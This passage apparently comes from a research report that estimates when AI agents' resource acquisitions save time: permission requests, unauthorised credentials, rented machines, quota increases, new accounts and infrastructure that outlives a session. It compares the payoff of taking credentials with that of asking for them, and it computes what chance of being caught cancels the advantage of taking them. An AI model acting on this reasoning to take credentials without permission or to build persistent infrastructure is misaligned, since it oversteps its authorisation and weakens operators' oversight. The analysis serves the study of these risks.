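| Quota increase | 15 min, 35 min, 3.3 h (A) | 15 min, 2 days, 4 days (M) | 3.08, 1.43, 1.08 (I) | 90, 70, 30% (A) | 0, 0.5, 1.5% (I) | 0.7 | 51 | 260 |
| New account with identity checks | 20 min, 1 h, 4 h (A) | 15 min, 4 h, 4 days (A) | 3.08, 1.43, 1.08 (I) | 90, 60, 30% (A) | 0, 0.5, 1.5% (I) | 0.8 | 9.7 | 290 |
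| Infrastructure that outlives the session | 15 min, 1 h, 2 h (A) | None | No speed-up; interruption risk 10, 2, 0.5% an hour (A) | 95, 80, 50% (A) | 0, 0.5, 1.5% (I) | 2.3 | 11 | 43 |

Only the wait for a quota increase has a published central value. The table can suggest whether an acquisition needs minutes, hours or days of remaining work to break even, but its exact figures mean little.

The speed-ups in the three compute rows assume four times as many processors and apply to 90% of the work (for example, training a model), 40% (coding with long tests) or 10% (web research). The 0.5% stopping risk for authorised acquisitions is based on the earlier estimate that roughly 1% of Claude Code turns are interrupted for slowness or excess, and assumes that about half of those interruptions end the run.

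Most of the half-hour assumed for a rented machine is for copying data and checking scripts, because starting the machine is quick. In Daemonology's *EC2 boot time benchmarking* (2021), Amazon's cloud took about 1.5 seconds to accept a request and another 6.9 seconds to report that the machine was running, with the operating system still to load. Depot's *Making EC2 boot time 8x faster* describes cutting the boot time from 40 seconds to 5, and the GPU rental company JarvisLabs says it cut its launch time from 8 seconds to under 2. Hao, Jiang and colleagues found in *An Empirical Analysis of VM Startup Times in Public IaaS Clouds* (2021) that start-up times vary significantly with machine type, location, operating system and system image size.

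The two-day wait for a quota increase comes from AWS. Google typically replies in about two business days, which can mean four days over a weekend. Some requests take minutes. AWS's *Amazon DynamoDB now supports auto-approval of quota adjustments* (2025) announced automatic approval for one of its database services, but requests for processors may not be as quick. In *It is taking ages for AWS to increase my vCPUs quota*, one person told the customer who had waited four days that their own changes had taken 15 minutes at most.

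AWS says that once a person has supplied a payment method and a code sent to their phone, a new account usually becomes active within minutes but can take up to 24 hours. In *Account verification stuck beyond stated window*, a customer reports waiting more than four days for verification after being told it would take at most two. *A Student's Detailed 2-Day Journey* describes a paid, verified Google Cloud account that still had no GPU quota after 48 hours. These complaints show that long delays and failures happen, but not how often.

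### A rented machine for a long computation

Suppose an agent is repairing a program, and running the tests takes 40% of its remaining time. A rented machine that runs them four times as fast would save 18 minutes per hour of remaining work, because the tests would take 6 minutes instead of 24.

The attempt succeeds 80% of the time if the run continues, and the run continues 99.5% of the time. The average saving is therefore 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.995 = 0.239 hours for each hour of remaining work. Setting up the machine takes 0.5 hours, and a 0.5% risk of losing three hours adds an average of 0.015 hours. The agent breaks even with 0.515/0.239 = 2.2 hours of work left. If it were training a model, the processors would accelerate 90% of the work, and it would break even with just under an hour of work left.

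This leaves out the rent. At the earlier estimate of $50 for an hour of agent time, each hour on a machine that rents for $5 an hour costs as much as 6 minutes of agent time. The rent reduces the saving from 18 minutes to about 14 and raises the break-even horizon to 2.8 hours. Above about $21 an hour, the rent exceeds the value of the time saved, so the machine never breaks even. A user with a deadline may value an hour at much more than $50 and accept a higher rent.

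### A machine that outlives the session

The estimate for lasting infrastructure counts only protection from interruptions. If the agent has a 2% chance per hour of losing all the work it does from now on, the earlier approximation (λR²/2) gives an expected loss of 0.01R² hours.

Getting the machine takes an hour and prevents the loss with probability 0.8 × 0.995 = 0.796. The average saving is 0.00796R² hours, and the attempt uses 1.015 hours, including the stopping risk. The saving equals the time used when R² = 127.5, so the break-even horizon is about 11.3 hours, compared with 10.9 hours in the exact calculation.

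With 10 hours left, the average saving is 48 minutes, less than the hour of set-up. With 20 hours left, it is more than three hours. Errors in the inputs matter less here than in the other rows. If the interruption risk were a quarter as high, the horizon would only double.

The 2% risk is a guess and may be too high for coding, because an agent that saves its files as it works may lose little when a session ends. It is more realistic for a long computation that keeps its results in memory until the end.

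### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time across its range and leaves the others at their central values.

| Acquisition | Largest effect | Horizon (hours) | Second-largest effect | Horizon (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission request | Wait | 0.4 to 24 | Speed-up | 0.7 to 1.9 |
| Credential without permission | Loss if stopped | 0.2 to 4.1 | Stopping risk | 0.3 to 3.0 |
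| Rented machine | Effort | 0.8 to 13 | Speed-up | 1.0 to 8.6 |
| Quota increase | Wait | 3.1 to 99 | Effort | 49 to 64 |
| New account | Wait | 5.9 to 102 | Effort | 5.9 to 26 |
| Lasting infrastructure | Interruption risk | 5.0 to 23 | Effort | 5.8 to 16 |

The wait is the largest factor in all three rows where someone else has to approve the acquisition. If the agent did nothing until the answer arrived, the horizon would rise from 0.9 to 2.3 hours for a permission request and from 51 to about 230 hours for a quota increase. Letting the agent work while it waits therefore helps more than any likely improvement in its requests.

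For a rented machine, the effort depends mainly on how much data the agent has to copy. Renting a machine close to where the data is stored may avoid most of that effort. The chance of success is never one of the two factors with the largest effect, partly because its assumed range goes no lower than 30%. An agent whose requests almost always fail would have a much longer horizon.

### Asking for access and taking it

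At the central values, the horizon is 52 minutes for asking for permission and 47 minutes for taking a credential, but the two are no longer close when the task is more valuable. A 5% risk of losing 20 hours, or a 3% risk of losing about 33 hours, is as bad as an hour of set-up. At $50 per hour of agent time, these losses are only $1,000 and about $1,700.

| Loss if stopped (L) | Value at $50 an hour | Horizon for asking (q = 0.5%) | Horizon for taking (q = 5%) |
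|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | $0 | 0.8 hours | 0.2 hours |
| 3 hours | $150 | 0.9 hours | 0.8 hours |
| 20 hours | $1,000 | 1.2 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 100 hours | $5,000 | 2.7 hours | 20 hours |

The two horizons are equal when L is about 3.5 hours. The agent breaks even sooner by taking the credential when L is lower than that, and by asking when L is higher.

An operator can use the same calculation to decide how much monitoring is enough. If the agent has 20 hours to lose, a 1.3% chance of being stopped makes taking the credential no better than asking. The chance has to be about 5.6% if the agent has three hours to lose, and 77% if it has nothing to lose. Modest monitoring can remove the time advantage of taking credentials, but only when the agent has hours to lose. There is no published figure for how often operators catch an agent that uses a credential without permission, so the 5%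 could be far from the truth.

### Comparison with current runs

Most stretches of agent work are shorter than the shortest central horizon in the table, which is 47 minutes. Only about one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasts longer than 45 minutes. Sessions usually contain several turns, though, and some users delegate much more work.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured how long Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work, was active each day. The median OpenAI employee ran it for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. At the 99th percentile, the recent daily total was about 71 hours, which requires several agents running at once. Usage outside OpenAI was much lower.

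Each total covers all of one person's tasks, so a single run is usually shorter. The totals also exclude gaps of more than 30 minutes between an agent's responses. This removes most of the time spent waiting for people, but it may also remove some long computations, where a faster machine would help most.

The size of requests supports a similar conclusion. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by May 2026, 70.2% of users had made at least one request that would take a person more than an hour. An agent working at four to eight times human speed would do an hour of human work in 8 to 15 minutes.

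Much longer runs are possible. In OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, GPT-5.3-Codex worked for about 25 hours without interruption to build a design tool from a detailed specification. This demonstration shows what an agent could do in early 2026, but not what users normally ask for.

At the central values, a permission request or an unauthorised credential can already save time on the larger tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate, which would take an agent half an hour to two hours. A rented machine can also save time on these tasks if most of the work is computation. For coding, it saves time only on slightly longer runs.

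A new account and lasting infrastructure save time only in the longest runs. An agent with 25 hours of work could open an account anytime in the first 15 hours and save time on average. Protecting its work could be worthwhile even later, because an interruption might also destroy the work it had already done. If none of that work were saved elsewhere, spending an hour on protection would be worthwhile until about 2.7 hours before the end.

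A quota increase that takes two days to approve does not break even in a 25-hour run. It could break even in a run of several days, like those in the July attack on Hugging Face. If approval took only 15 minutes, the break-even horizon would be about three hours, and the increase would be useful in many long runs.

Different inputs could change this order. Five of the six acquisitions break even in under an hour if every input is favourable, but none does within 25 hours if every input is unfavourable. Most real cases probably fall well inside these limits, since the inputs are unlikely to be all good or all bad.

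### Why the gains may be smaller

The figures in the table are for an agent that knows its chance of success and the stopping risk. A wrong estimate of either can turn an expected gain into a loss. Suppose an agent with three hours of work left thinks it has an 80% chance of setting up a rented machine, and so expects to save 12 minutes. If the true chance is 35%, it will lose 12 minutes on average.

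Misjudging the risk of being stopped can be worse. Suppose an agent has an hour of work left and would lose three hours if stopped. If it estimates the risk at 1%, it might take a credential, expecting to gain 11 minutes. If the risk is really 20%, it loses 26 minutes on average.

Agents are more likely to attempt an acquisition when they overestimate how much it will save. The acquisitions they attempt will therefore tend to save less than they expected, even if their estimates are right on average across all the acquisitions they consider.

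Agents may also pursue things that have no use. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent moving through a grid reliably collected a key it needed to open a door. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the key still influenced the agent's behaviour. It is unclear how common this problem is in real work, because a grid is much simpler than an office task and agents rarely took useless shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*.

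The better-supported reason to expect smaller gains is that extra processors speed up only part of the work. Suppose the model itself takes 85% of the time, which is well within the range reported in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics*. If a rented machine makes the rest four times as fast, the agent saves only 11% of the remaining work, and its break-even horizon is 5.8 hours, longer than almost any ordinary task. This limit doesn't apply to a login that replaces hours of searching, or to protection against interruptions.

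### Why the gains may be larger

The table also assumes that the agent has a fallback. Without one, the incentive can be far stronger. Suppose a finished task is worth four hours of agent time, and the agent can complete it only with a particular credential. Trying to take the credential requires three minutes and succeeds 80% of the time, and the task then takes another hour. If the agent cares only about finishing, the attempt is worthwhile unless the stopping risk is above about 98%.

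Agents in *Instrumental Choices* responded to a missing fallback much less strongly than this. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues examined the logs of every recorded shortcut and confirmed 83 in which the agent was pursuing its task. The agent had tried the official route first in 74 of these. An agent's incentive can therefore change during a run, because it may begin with a fallback and much to lose, then find that the official route does not work and have little left to lose.

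Long waits may also be less common than the table suggests. OpenAI reports that people intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully between January and July 2026. An agent that asks for access while someone is already helping may get an answer immediately. With a one-minute wait, the horizon for a permission request falls from 52 minutes to 23.

Sharing lowers the horizon too. Suppose five agents have equal amounts of work left and one opens an account that all five can use. At the central values, each needs 5.9 hours of remaining work for the group to break even, instead of the 9.7 hours one agent would need alone. However many agents share the account, the horizon stays above five hours, because the others have to keep working at the old speed until the account is ready.

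How much this matters depends on the workplace. Johnston and colleagues found that 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI ran at least five agents at once at some point in a week. About two-thirds of users at other organisations never ran more than one at a time.

An acquisition can also outlast the task that prompted it. Suppose a quota increase provides a machine that stays available, and each later job has two hours of work. Under the central estimates for speed-up and chance of success, the machine saves an average of 25 minutes per job, so two jobs make up for the 35 minutes of effort. These jobs can be much shorter than the 51-hour horizon in the table because the wait is over before they begin.

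Users already keep some kinds of preparation for later, such as the instructions and tools that Codex lets them save as "skills" for agents to reuse. Johnston and colleagues report that the share of active users whose agents used at least one skill in a week rose from 5.4% at the start of March 2026 to 26.6% in mid-June. A skill that explains how to reach a company database, for example, could reduce the effort for every later agent. A user who expects several similar jobs can also request the quota or access before the first one starts.
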